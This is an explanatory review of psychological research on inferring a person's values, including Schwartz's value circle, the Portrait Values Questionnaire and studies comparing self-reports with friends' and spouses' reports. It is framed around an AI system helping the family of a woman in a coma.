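# How well can an AI recover a person's values from records and other people's accounts?

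## What would count as recovering a person's values?

We usually find out what people value by asking them. When a person is unconscious, dead or absent, an AI system may have to rely only on what the person wrote and what others say about them. Suppose a fifty-two-year-old woman has been in a coma since a car accident. Her phone holds ten years of messages, and her husband and two friends, one from school and one from work, know her well. The family asks an AI system to read the messages, interview her husband and friends, and say what she cares about most, because other people now have to decide on her treatment, whether to sell the house and who looks after her mother.

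To recover a person's values, an AI has to learn how she ranks her broad goals, and roughly how much more one matters to her than another, well enough to apply this to choices she never wrote about. An accurate biography would not be enough, because the AI could get every job and friendship right and still be wrong about whether she would put her mother's comfort ahead of her own savings.

*Basic Human Values*, Schwartz's overview of the theory that most researchers in the field use, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. A value such as security or the welfare of others is not tied to a particular object, as an attitude towards a political party or a neighbour is, so it can inform a decision the person has never faced before.

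A trait, unlike a value, is a stable tendency in how a person thinks, feels and behaves. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, explain the difference with creativity. We call people creative only if they do creative things, so the trait summarises behaviour. A person who values creativity thinks it is important and wants to be creative, but may never do anything creative. Messages record behaviour, so they are more direct evidence of traits than of values.

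Values also need to be separated from beliefs and preferences. In *AI and My Values*, a study of chatbots that infer values from conversation, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) define values as what a person deems important, beliefs as what the person takes to be true, and preferences as what the person picks over something else. Suppose the messages show that the woman phoned her mother every Sunday. She may have believed that her mother was lonely, and she may have preferred Sunday to Saturday. Neither fact settles which value lay behind the calls, because both concern for her mother and a wish to avoid a scene would explain them. Schwartz makes the same distinction between benevolence, which gives people an inner motive to cooperate, and conformity, which leads them to cooperate to avoid trouble for themselves. An AI that confuses the two will fit the woman's past behavior but go wrong the first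 time she has to choose between her mother's welfare and her mother's approval.

### Schwartz's circle

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, derived his list of values from three problems that people everywhere have to solve: meeting their bodily needs, coordinating with one another, and keeping their groups alive and well. His original 1992 theory has ten values in four "higher-order" categories, and a later version has nineteen values.

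| Higher-order group | Original value | What the person wants | Narrower values in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (protecting one's public image) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards | Achievement |
| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
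| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Stimulation |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independence | Of thought; of action |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The good of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The good of people close by | Caring; dependability |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping up custom and religion | Tradition; humility |
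| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Interpersonal; rules |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so its first and last values, power and security, are also neighbours. Neighbouring values share a motive, so a single action can serve both. For example, a person who strives for success often gains authority too. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when a taste for novelty weakens old customs. Openness to change therefore lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. People differ a great deal in which values they put first, but much less in which values they find hard to combine.

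The circle of values is continuous, like a colour wheel, so the number of values it is divided into is a matter of convenience. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into nineteen in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* and tested the division on 6,059 people in ten countries. Their analyses distinguished all nineteen values and largely confirmed the predicted order. The finer division can matter. They cite surveys by Vecchione and others in Italy, Spain and Germany, in which people who valued societal security tended to expect harm from immigration, while valuing personal security did not predict this. An AI that reports only that the woman "values security" does not specify whether she is concerned about her own safety or the country's stability.

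The circle also lets evidence about one value count towards others. For example, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports that religiosity usually correlates most positively with tradition and least positively with hedonism, and that the correlations fall step by step along both sides of the circle between them. Good evidence that the woman cares about tradition is therefore weaker evidence that she cares about conformity, and evidence that she doesn't value hedonism. But these are patterns across many people. An AI that relies on them is assuming she is typical, and could be wrong if she is devout but also loves parties.

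### The questionnaire

Most of the research measures values with some version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of a person, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and rate how similar that person is to them, typically on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The revised form has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values, and most people finish it in under eight minutes. Unlike an older instrument, which had people rate abstract words such as "equality" or "wealth", the portraits don't require people to have already put their values into words.

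Another advantage of the format is that someone else can fill it in. If "like me" becomes "like her", her husband's answers are an informant report on the same scale as her self-report. An AI can also answer the same items from her messages. Yun and colleagues compared answers of this kind with what participants said about themselves.

Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually centre the ratings by subtracting each respondent's average rating from each of that respondent's value scores. If a woman rates tradition 5 and stimulation 3, and her average over all items is 4.5, her centred scores are +0.5 and −1.5. Her husband, who gives lower ratings overall, describes her with a 4 and a 2, and his average is 3.5. His raw ratings are each one point lower than hers, but the centred scores are identical. Schwartz's reason for centring is that behaviour depends on trade-offs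 between values, and so on how important each value is relative to the others.

Centring removes a person's average rating, though. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that this average can carry meaning, because someone who gives every value a low rating may not live by principles much. Centred scores also add up to roughly zero, so an AI that overrates one of the woman's values must underrate others. They are still the natural choice for decisions that trade one of her goals against another, and Parks-Leduc and colleagues recommend correcting for how people use the scale. An easy safeguard is to run the analysis with and without centring, as in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*.

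### The traits closest to values

Psychologists have studied how well people judge one another's traits far more than how well they judge values, so some of the evidence has to come from traits. The two dominant models are the Big Five (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) and HEXACO, which has six traits and whose main addition is Honesty-Humility. As Lee and Ashton define it in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, people high on Honesty-Humility avoid manipulating others, feel little temptation to break rules and have no interest in luxury or special status. This is nearly the opposite of Schwartz's power value. People high on Openness are curious, imaginative, absorbed by art and nature, and drawn to unusual ideas, which overlaps with self-direction. *Seeing Me, Seeing You*, a set of nine studies of how people judge strangers, identifies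 Honesty-Humility, followed by Openness, as the traits most strongly linked to values.

Findings about personality traits are only a partial guide to a person's values. Parks-Leduc and colleagues pooled 60 studies and found links between traits and values that made sense but were not generally large. The size of these links depends partly on the scoring. Borg and Bardi note that power correlates at −.57 with agreeableness when researchers centre the value ratings, and at −.25 when they do not. *HEXACO personality and Schwartz's personal values* (Anglim, Knowles and colleagues, 2017) examines how well a person's whole trait profile predicts each of the ten values. Among 1,244 adults, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was .39 without Honesty-Humility, .45 with it, and .53 with the narrower facets that make up each trait. A correlation of .53 corresponds to 28 per cent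 of the variance, so even a detailed personality profile leaves most of the measured differences in values unexplained. Emotional stability is the poorest guide because its links to values are the weakest.

### Scoring an answer that nobody can check

Nobody can observe a person's values directly, so every accuracy figure measures agreement with some stand-in for them. There are several ways to compute that agreement.

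The most common measure of recovery is a correlation across people. In *Value structure and priorities*, Skimina and Cieciuch (2018) had 422 Poles, nearly all in pairs of friends, partners or relatives, fill in a values questionnaire once for themselves and once for the other person. The correlation between self-reports and informant reports was .47 for self-enhancement. If scores follow a bell curve, then for two people picked at random, the one with the higher informant rating will also have the higher self-rating about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation doesn't detect errors that are the same for everyone, so it would still be .47 if every informant rated self-enhancement a full point too high.

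The woman's family would care more about how closely the AI's ranking of her values matches her own. An AI can score well on this while knowing little about her, because most people rank their values similarly. In the Polish study, self-reports and informant reports both placed dependability towards one's own circle third out of nineteen on average, and the two average rankings correlated at .95. Yet the correlation across people for dependability was only .20, because informants knew that people generally value it but had little idea who valued it more than others. An AI could likewise use what it knows about people in general to rank her values without seeing anything on her phone. Its score is therefore informative only when compared with the score of its prior, the ranking it would guess for anyone before seeing evidence about them.

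A tougher test is to have the AI predict a person's later choices, for example by giving it her messages up to 2021 and asking what she decided afterwards. This avoids relying on anyone's description of her, but the AI may predict correctly from her habits or her bank balance rather than her values.

People who answer the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, do not give all the same answers, and an AI should not be expected to agree with a person more than she agrees with herself. Retest-normalised accuracy accounts for this by dividing the AI's agreement with the person by her agreement with her own earlier answers. If she repeats 80 per cent of her answers and the AI matches 68 per cent, the normalised figure is 85 per cent. The ratio can mislead when a person is inconsistent. If she repeats only half of her answers, an AI that matches 45 per cent scores 90 per cent, even though it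 gets most of her answers wrong.

A related adjustment deals with imprecise questionnaires. Random error in either report drags their correlation down, and a standard formula estimates what it would be without that error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one report × reliability of the other)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how consistent the items of a scale are with one another. If the observed correlation is .47 and both reliabilities are .70, the correction divides .47 by .70, which gives about .67. In Skimina and Cieciuch's study, the reliabilities for self-enhancement were .69 and .72, and the corrected correlation was also about .67. For humility, the reliabilities were only .48 and .49, so the correction roughly doubled the correlation, from .27 to .56.

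The formula assumes that the errors in the two reports are random, unrelated to each other and unrelated to the value itself. Couples' reports may well violate that assumption. If the woman has an overly generous picture of herself and her husband has picked it up from her, their shared error counts as agreement, and the correction magnifies it. Underestimating the reliability of the reports also makes the corrected figure too high. The corrected figure describes error-free questionnaires, which nobody has, so the uncorrected figure of .47 applies to an AI that must work from the husband's actual answers.

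The family could run only the test on the woman's later choices, and only for decisions her phone recorded. The other scores need her own answers to a questionnaire, which few people have filled in before an accident. Researchers have to measure the accuracy of those scores on people who can still answer, then assume it carries over to those who cannot.

### Professed, shown or endorsed

Each way of scoring also rests on an assumption about what the right answer is. Comparison with a questionnaire treats the values a person professes as the right answer. These are the easiest to collect, but people may adjust their answers to look good. Skimina and Cieciuch note that this risk seems greater for values than for traits, because values are more evaluative.

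If recovering a person's values means predicting their choices, the target is the values shown in their behavior. Economists have long inferred "revealed preferences" from what people choose, and much of machine learning does the same. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons, so a record of choices misses much of what the values mean to them. People also make mistakes, and they choose under constraint. Schwartz gives the example of parents who cut back on risky pursuits because they have children to look after. Ten quiet years in the woman's messages might mean that she cared little for adventure, or that she had a daughter at home.

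The remaining candidate is what she would endorse on reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes this as the answer a person would give if they had learned of their own biases, had all the relevant knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The same paper raises doubts about whether the idea is well defined for actual human beings. It also uses "values" to mean all of a person's detailed preferences, which would be much more to recover than nineteen broad goals. No message or questionnaire records such an answer, so an AI would have to extrapolate to it, and none of the scores above would show whether it had succeeded.

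The values a person professes, the values her behavior suggests, and the values she would endorse on reflection can differ. Suppose the woman always wrote that family came first but worked sixty hours a week. Her calendar would suggest that she valued achievement rather than the benevolence she professed. On reflection, she might have said that she worked for her family, or that she regretted working so much. An AI could be right about any one of these targets and wrong about the others, so a claim of accuracy has to specify its target, regardless of which should take priority when they conflict.

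A description of a person's values also needs a date, because values can change. According to Schwartz, people tend to give more weight to values they can attain and less to those they can't, except that they value power and security more when these are hard to attain. For example, people whose jobs allow them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more. The oldest messages on the phone may accurately show what the woman valued at forty-two, but her priorities may have changed since then.

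## Who judges a person's character better, the person or those who know them?

Suppose the woman often called herself selfish in her messages, while her husband says she is the most generous person he knows. An AI that has both accounts must decide how far to trust each. Psychologists have studied the accuracy of these two kinds of account for decades, mostly for traits. In the most useful studies, they compare each description with independent evidence, such as recorded behaviour, test scores or grades. People know some things about themselves better than their friends do, but their friends know other things better, so neither is the better judge overall.

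### How an observer gets someone right

In 1995 the psychologist David Funder proposed the realistic accuracy model to explain how people judge another person's character correctly. The model has four steps, and the judgement fails if any of them fails.

Funder uses courage as an example in *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton). A brave man may go for years without facing anything that calls for bravery, and in that time nobody can tell how brave he is. If he then runs into a burning house and rescues the family, he has done something relevant to the trait. An acquaintance can learn from this cue only if it is available to her, meaning she is there to see it, and if she detects it, which she may not if she has just broken her glasses. She also has to use the cue correctly, by concluding that he is brave rather than, for example, reckless.

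Some traits pass these steps more easily than others. Talkative people talk in almost any company, but a tendency to worry may stay hidden until something provokes it. In *Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance*, researchers tested the relevance step by filming fifty people in one socially stressful situation and three less stressful ones, then having strangers judge how neurotic they were. The strangers judged more accurately from the stressful situation. Similarly, the woman's friend from work may never have seen her with her mother, so he could lack the evidence he needs even if he is an excellent judge of people.

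Observers who agree with one another are not necessarily right. The W. W. Norton textbook describes an experiment by Blackman and Funder in which people watched between five and thirty minutes of videotaped conversations and then described one of the speakers. Those who watched longer agreed with one another hardly any more than those who watched less (.26 against .24), but they agreed more with the speaker's self-description (.27 against .21). Funder's explanation is that first impressions rest on stereotypes that observers share, so observers can agree while being largely wrong. If the woman's husband and friends all describe her as a devoted daughter, they may have seen the same devotion, or they may share an idea of what daughters are like.

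### Two rules for whom to trust

Funder's model explains when observers judge a person well, but not when they do better than the person. To explain that, Simine Vazire, a psychologist then at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model. Under this model, people should be better judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to observe, such as anxiety, because others cannot feel what they feel. Others should be better judges of traits that are highly evaluative, meaning very desirable or very undesirable, because people have too much at stake to see themselves clearly. Vazire and Carlson trace blind spots in self-knowledge to a lack of information and to motivated distortion. This distortion can also lead some people to underrate themselves, as the woman may have done when she called herself selfish.

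Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person*, tested the model on 165 people. They rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers also rated each of them. To measure what the participants were really like without relying on anyone's ratings, Vazire gave them tasks in a laboratory. She describes one of these in her essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010). To measure anxiety, she had participants give a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies to a stern-looking experimenter. Coders then watched the videos for signs such as nervous movements of the hands and mouth. Other measures covered self-esteem, talkativeness, assertiveness, intelligence and creativity.

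People rated their own anxiety and self-esteem (neuroticism) more accurately than their friends did, but friends were more accurate about their intelligence and creativity (intellect). The two were equally accurate about talkativeness and assertiveness (extraversion), and Vazire notes in *Knowing Others and Being Known* that even complete strangers judge such traits fairly well. The tie was slightly surprising, because her essay argues that close acquaintances should have the advantage in judging overt behaviour.

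Friends overestimated participants' intelligence but were better than the participants themselves at judging who was more intelligent. Friends' ratings were often higher than self-ratings, but the people they rated highest tended to score highest on the tests. Self-ratings were less inflated but had almost no relationship to the scores, because some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves.

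The evidence for the second rule, however, was thin. Vazire tested it on intelligence and creativity, which are abilities that researchers can measure, but her advice to trust friends on whether someone is selfish or callous goes well beyond that. Smith and colleagues, whom Vazire and Mehl cite, studied a trait closer to these, hostility. Spouses' ratings of their partners' hostility correlated with the severity of calcification in the partners' coronary arteries, while the partners' ratings of themselves did not. In a project report on the grants database Grantome, Vazire called her laboratory evidence preliminary and described follow-up studies of behaviour such as bragging. Her team was still coding the recordings, but early analyses suggested that people may describe their own moral behaviour inaccurately.

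### Four days of recordings

People may behave differently at home than when giving a speech in a laboratory. To observe more ordinary behavior, Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, had 80 students wear a small audio recorder from Friday to Tuesday. It switched on for thirty seconds every twelve and a half minutes, and the students could not tell when. Assistants listened to about 300 clips per student and noted whether the student was talking, laughing, watching television and so on. The students had already rated how much they did each of these things compared with the average person. Up to three people who knew them well, mostly friends and parents, rated each student on the same scale.

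Across twenty behaviours, self-ratings and the informants' combined ratings both had an average correlation of .26 with the recordings. The average for a single friend was .23, so the informants did not match the accuracy of self-ratings simply because their ratings were combined. These correlations are low partly because four days of short clips are a rough measure of how someone usually lives. In a separate survey, 61 people had expected the self to be the better judge of every behaviour on the list except laughing.

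Self-ratings and informants' ratings were equally accurate on average, but their accuracy differed by behavior. Students better predicted how much they argued (a correlation of .28 with the recordings, against −.05 for informants), while informants better predicted how often the students went to class (.33 against .07). Both predicted television watching well, at .55 for self-ratings and .39 for informants. Combining the two kinds of rating raised the average correlation to .33, a modest gain over either alone.

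Vazire and Mehl also checked whether a behaviour's desirability or visibility explained who judged it more accurately. Informants were more accurate about more desirable behaviours, as the second rule would suggest, but visibility made no significant difference. They considered this inconclusive because they had only twenty behaviours. Arguing does not fit the second rule well, since it is unflattering to admit, yet the students knew more about their own arguing than their friends and families did. It also appeared in only about one clip in 500. For an AI trying to recover values, the main limit is that a microphone picks up laughter and phone calls but does not easily show whether someone was being helpful or respectful.

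### How much observers agree, and what they can predict

Single studies like these involve a few dozen or a few hundred people. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) pooled 263 samples with about 44,000 people. The table shows the average correlation between a person's self-rating and one observer's rating, with no correction for imprecise questionnaires.

| Trait | Spouse | Parent | Friend | Work colleague | Stranger |
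|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .50 | .36 | .40 | .24 | .22 |
| Conscientiousness | .46 | .36 | .38 | .18 | .13 |
| Openness | .44 | .36 | .37 | .20 | .12 |
| Emotional stability | .43 | .34 | .33 | .14 | .08 |
| Agreeableness | .40 | .28 | .29 | .23 | .09 |

Closeness mattered more than time spent together. Colleagues who see someone every working day agreed with that person's self-rating only a little better than strangers did. Parents did no better than friends, even though they had known their children longest. The gap between spouses and strangers was widest for emotional stability, which is largely hidden, and narrowest for extraversion, which is easy to see. On these figures, the woman's husband is the AI's best single witness, and the usefulness of her friend from work depends on how close they are.

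Spouses and parents agreed with self-ratings less on agreeableness, the trait closest to caring about other people, than on any other trait. Funder had suggested that people hide undesirable behaviour, which would deprive observers of cues. Connelly and Ones found that the disagreement arose mainly in the later steps of his model, where observers had the cues but interpreted them differently. This may be because how kind a person seems depends on how much the observer likes them. If so, the husband's report that his wife is generous partly reflects how much he likes her.

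Two observers' ratings of the same person correlated at only .32 to .43, depending on the trait. Connelly and Ones calculated that a typical trait rating needs about ten observers to reach a reliability of .80, or five when friends or relatives are judging extraversion. The AI has accounts from three. The calculation also assumes that observers' errors are unrelated, which would be false if they shared stereotypes.

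An observer's rating of a person's conscientiousness predicted achievement better than the person's own rating. One observer's rating correlated with academic performance at .41, compared with .25 and .18 for self-ratings in two earlier meta-analyses. For job performance, the correlation was .29 for one observer's rating and .20 for self-ratings. These correlations are corrected for imprecise measures of performance, but not for imprecise ratings. Adding the person's own rating to the observer's raised the correlation with job performance only from .29 to .31.

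This is limited evidence that observers are better judges in general. The job figure for observers comes from only seven samples with 1,190 people, and the self-ratings come from other studies. Most of the observers also knew the person from work or school, so they had seen the behaviour they were predicting. This may not fully explain their advantage, because in one study of 97 people that Connelly and Ones cite, friends' ratings also predicted job performance considerably better than self-ratings. But self-ratings and observers' ratings predicted the impression people made on strangers about equally well.

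### Why equal averages can hide large errors

On average, people rate themselves about as favorably as those who know them do, so an AI would have little reason to mark down every self-description. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* (Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly, 2019) compared average self-ratings and informant ratings of the same people on the Big Five, using 152 samples with 33,033 people. The difference was about four hundredths of a standard deviation. Only strangers gave clearly different ratings, and theirs were harsher.

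Self-ratings and other people's ratings can have the same average and spread but disagree about individuals. Suppose four women rate their own generosity at 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their husbands rate them at 5, 4, 3 and 2. Both sets average 3.5 and have the same spread, but the husbands rank the women in reverse order. It therefore does not follow, as Florida Tech's summary of this work, *373 Self-Report Accuracy*, concludes, that "How we view ourselves is how others view us!"

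Real couples agree much better than that, but not closely. On agreeableness, the correlation between self-ratings and spouses' ratings is .40. If both sets of ratings have the same average and spread and follow a bell curve, the two ratings will differ by more than one standard deviation in about 36 per cent of couples. The spouse gives the higher rating in half of those couples and the lower one in the other half, so the gaps cancel in the average, but a family dealing with one woman still faces the gap between her rating and her spouse's.

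Equal averages do not show that either side is right, since both could be too kind. Strangers' harsher ratings might mean that people are too critical of those they don't know, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or that friends and relatives overrate a person as much as she overrates herself. Researchers would need an outside measure, like the one Vazire used, to choose between these explanations.

### Later tests of the model

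Later studies fit the first rule better than the second. In a 2021 study, *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions*, strangers picked up what was distinctive about a person roughly twice as well on easily observed qualities as on less visible ones. Their judgements of the less visible qualities were also closer to what people in general are like. Assuming that someone is typical is sensible when there is little else to go on, but it can lead an observer to give a confident and plausible description of someone's inner life that would fit almost anyone.

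The second rule has had mixed results. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested six abilities in 233 fourteen-year-olds and 215 eighteen-year-olds, and compared the scores with self-ratings and peer ratings. All six abilities are desirable, so under the rule peers should judge each of them better. Among the younger students, only peers could judge verbal intelligence. But both the students and their peers had some insight into numerical intelligence and creativity, although friends had been the better judges of creativity in 2010. *Believing in one's abilities*, which combines this study with later ones by the same group, reports that people mostly knew better than others how well they understood themselves and dealt with other people. Skill in dealing with people is both desirable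 and at least partly visible, so that result conflicts with the model.

Longer-term evidence gives more support to observers' ratings. Luan, Poorthuis and colleagues (2019), in *Unique Predictive Power of Other-Rated Personality*, followed 186 German adolescents over 18 years. Ratings by parents and friends helped predict later personality and life outcomes even after controlling for self-ratings, most consistently for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. The observers therefore knew something that the adolescents' self-ratings didn't capture, but the study doesn't show that they were better judges.

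Levels of agreement may also differ between groups. A 2021 study of Chinese adolescents, *The Influence of Actual Appraisals of Peers on the Self-Appraisals of Personality*, found fairly strong agreement between self-ratings and peer ratings on extraversion, weak agreement on openness, and no significant agreement on agreeableness, conscientiousness or emotional stability. Without an outside measure, such a result cannot show whether the adolescents or their peers were mistaken.

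### What the two rules predict for values

Values are inner, so under Vazire's first rule the woman is the better judge of her own. Other people saw her call her mother every Sunday, but only she could know whether she did it out of love or to avoid a quarrel. Values are also highly evaluative, arguably more so than traits, so under the second rule her husband and friends are the better judges. Vazire recommends trusting people about their own mental life and their friends about whether they are selfish. Both pieces of advice apply to the question of whether the woman cared about other people for their own sake.

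The two rules leave open which should count for more, but the balance probably differs from one value to another. Independence of thought is hard for others to see, and most people can admit to it or deny it without embarrassment, so the person should be the better judge. A taste for novelty shows in how someone spends her holidays and is not especially shameful or admirable, which suggests that she and those who know her can judge it about equally well. A wish for power is unflattering to admit, and colleagues may notice it before the person does. Benevolence is the hardest case because it is flattering to claim, and others can see the kind acts but not the motive.

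Funder's steps suggest that observers can correct a person's flattering view of herself only if the relevant cues reach them. The friends in the 2010 test had presumably heard the participants talk, make jokes and solve problems, so they had plenty of evidence about intelligence. When a value is both flattering and hidden, the person's own account may be distorted, and her friends' accounts may be little more than guesses based on what people are usually like. In that case neither source would be reliable, even if they agreed.

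Researchers cannot easily find out how often this happens, because they have no test of benevolence comparable to the intelligence test Vazire used. Most studies of values can show only how closely a person's own account agrees with other people's.

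## How accurately do friends and relatives report someone's values?

People who know someone well roughly agree with her about what her values are, nearly as closely as they agree with her about her traits. This agreement is usually a little under .5 for broad groups of values and averages about .3 for narrower ones. For a few of the narrower values, informants do only slightly better than guessing.

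Psychological theories differ on how easily other people can judge someone's values. As Dobewall (2013) explains in *Human values and subjective well-being*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Tartu in Estonia, Schwartz's theory suggests that values are hard to judge from outside, because observers have to infer them from actions and one action can serve several values. But the psychologists McCrae and Costa think that people form values as their traits interact with their surroundings. On that view, others should be able to observe values more directly than the underlying traits.

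### Values compared with traits

In *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014) compared how closely people's descriptions of themselves matched other people's descriptions of them, for values and for Big Five personality traits. The thesis, which includes an earlier version of the paper, describes two Estonian samples of about a hundred people each. Participants filled in a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a second values questionnaire built from Estonian words, and a Big Five questionnaire. People who knew them well answered the same items about them.

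The median correlation was .47 for Schwartz's four higher-order groups, .50 for the six Estonian value factors and .51 for the Big Five. Correlations for the four groups ranged only from .43 to .50. After correction for imprecise questionnaires, the medians were .65 for the four groups and .68 for the traits. The paper concludes that people can judge the values of those they know well "with remarkable accuracy". That seems generous, since a correlation of .47 corresponds to 22 per cent of the variance.

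*Enda ja teiste hinnangute kokkulangevus väärtustes ja nende võrdlus isiksuse seadumustega* (Anijalg, 2013), a student paper from the same university, reached a less favourable conclusion. It analysed ratings of 101 students, most of whom were rated by two friends or acquaintances. Agreement averaged .41 for values and .57 for traits. Extraversion, at .74, accounts for much of that gap, and the median for the five traits was .51, the same as in the published paper. Anijalg used the same questionnaires and data that Toivo Aavik, one of Dobewall's co-authors, had collected in 2011, so the two papers probably share participants too. They are better treated as one body of evidence than as two conflicting studies.

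Skimina and Cieciuch cite a 2016 study by McDonald and Letzring in which participants thought values were more visible than traits, but judged traits more accurately when the researchers compared answers item by item. People may therefore overestimate how well they can see what others care about.

### Agreement on nineteen values

Skimina and Cieciuch's study of 422 Poles has the most detailed figures. The table gives the correlation between self-reports and informant reports for each value, before and after correction for imprecise questionnaires.

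| Value | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | .53 | .78 |
| Tradition | .51 | .63 |
| Power: resources | .49 | .64 |
| Security: personal | .41 | .56 |
| Conformity: rules | .41 | .51 |
| Universalism: concern | .39 | .53 |
| Achievement | .38 | .57 |
| Benevolence: caring | .38 | .50 |
| Self-direction: thought | .37 | .59 |
| Universalism: nature | .36 | .41 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | .35 | .47 |
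| Stimulation | .34 | .55 |
| Power: dominance | .34 | .46 |
| Self-direction: action | .31 | .47 |
| Humility | .27 | .56 |
| Universalism: tolerance | .23 | .37 |
| Security: societal | .21 | .34 |
| Benevolence: dependability | .20 | .29 |
| Face | .17 | .35 |

Informants reported hedonism most accurately, both before and after correction. They reported face, the wish to protect one's public image, least accurately before correction, and dependability towards one's own circle least accurately after it. The top three values tend to show in how someone spends her evenings, her religious holidays and her money. Informants also knew much more about whether a person valued her own safety than about whether she valued the country's, perhaps because the country's safety rarely comes up at home.

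But visibility cannot be the whole explanation. A taste for novelty should be easier to see than independence of thought, but agreement was slightly lower for novelty. Achievement was among the most visible values in McDonald and Letzring's study, yet it was not among the values with the highest agreement in either study.

Agreement averaged .35 over all nineteen values, and Lee and colleagues had earlier found an average of .29 for the ten original values. Agreement on the four broad groups was higher, at .44 to .56, partly because a score built from many items is more reliable. The husband of the woman in the coma could probably tell an AI whether she leaned towards tradition or novelty, but the family's decisions may depend on something narrower, such as how far she felt bound to look after her mother herself.

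None of these studies shows whether spouses know a person's values better than friends do. Skimina and Cieciuch published only combined correlations for friends, partners and relatives. Anijalg expected married couples to agree most, as they do about traits, but had too few couples to check.

### Is concern for others the hardest value to report?

In Anijalg's sample of 101 students, agreement was weakest for self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people and for nature. The correlation was .31, compared with .40 for conservation, .45 for openness to change and .47 for self-enhancement. This ranking is uncertain because the sample is small. The 95 per cent confidence interval around .31 runs from about .12 to .48, so the true correlation could be as high as the one for self-enhancement.

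The Polish study shows a similar but weaker pattern. Of the four groups of values, self-transcendence again had the lowest agreement, at .44, but openness and self-enhancement were only slightly higher, at .47. Correcting for random error widens the gap, to .51 against .59 and .67, because informants and participants answered the self-transcendence items fairly consistently, so less of their disagreement on those items came from random error.

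Agreement on caring for people close to oneself (.38) and on concern for equality and justice (.39) was above the average for all nineteen narrower values, which suggests that low agreement does not extend to every kind of concern for others. Agreement was lower on tolerance and dependability, which nearly everyone values, and this reduced the average for the group.

Reports of behaviour show a similar pattern. Anijalg describes a 2009 study by Pozzebon and Ashton in which students and their acquaintances rated how often the students did things that express each of the ten values. Agreement was above .50 for stimulation, hedonism and tradition, but below .40 for benevolence, power and security. Given these results and the low agreement on agreeableness among spouses and parents, concern for others is probably harder than average to report, though it is not clearly the hardest and the difference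 appears modest.

### Honesty, guilt and moral character

Some researchers measure moral character instead, as a set of traits. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* surveyed well-acquainted pairs about Honesty-Humility and guilt proneness, a tendency to feel bad about one's own wrongdoing. Agreement was moderately high on both traits, even after controlling for real and assumed similarity between the two people. Low scores went with more delinquency, unethical decisions and misconduct at work, whether people rated themselves or were rated by the other member of the pair.

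In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues gave 173 people and 493 of their friends, relatives and acquaintances a broader questionnaire, covering fairness, honesty, compassion, temperance, moral concern and general morality. The informants agreed with the person and with one another about how moral the person was overall and about the person's particular strengths and weaknesses.

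A more recent analysis is less encouraging. Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, divided moral impressions of 458 people into what the person and informants both saw, what only the person saw, and what only informants saw, and separated out raters' general tendency to be positive. *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports that in a sample of 266 students, the shared view explained less than a fifth of the impressions and the person's own distinct view explained about a quarter.

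The choice of traits may explain some of the difference. Honesty-Humility covers greed and modesty as well as sincerity, and Helzer and colleagues note that earlier work found much lower agreement on sincerity than on the rest. A friend can see that someone buys expensive watches, but has more trouble telling whether that person's compliments are sincere.

Pringle and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as more moral than the view they shared with their informants also endorsed various moral principles more strongly. Both measures came from the same person, which could inflate the link. Still, this is the study's most important finding for an AI interested in values, because some of what people profess to value may belong to a view of themselves that their friends don't have.

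### Stability and prediction

Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values*, compared reports made three years apart and found that informants' reports of values were as stable as people's own. This was true both of who scored higher than whom and of how each person's values ranked against one another. The reports are therefore not mostly noise, but they may still be inaccurate, since a husband may misunderstand his wife in the same way both times.

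A better test would be whether informants' reports of people's values add to what the people's own reports predict about their behaviour. Evidence on this is scarce. In 2018, Skimina and Cieciuch proposed such a test for the value of achievement, using some objective behaviour as the criterion. The closest results concern either traits or self-reported values.

Pozzebon and Ashton found that students' ratings of their values predicted their own reports of their behaviour with an average multiple correlation of .49, and their acquaintances' reports of that behaviour with .37. The drop suggests that some of the first correlation arises because the same person answered both questionnaires. But .37 is still substantial, so self-reported values do correspond to behaviour that other people can see.

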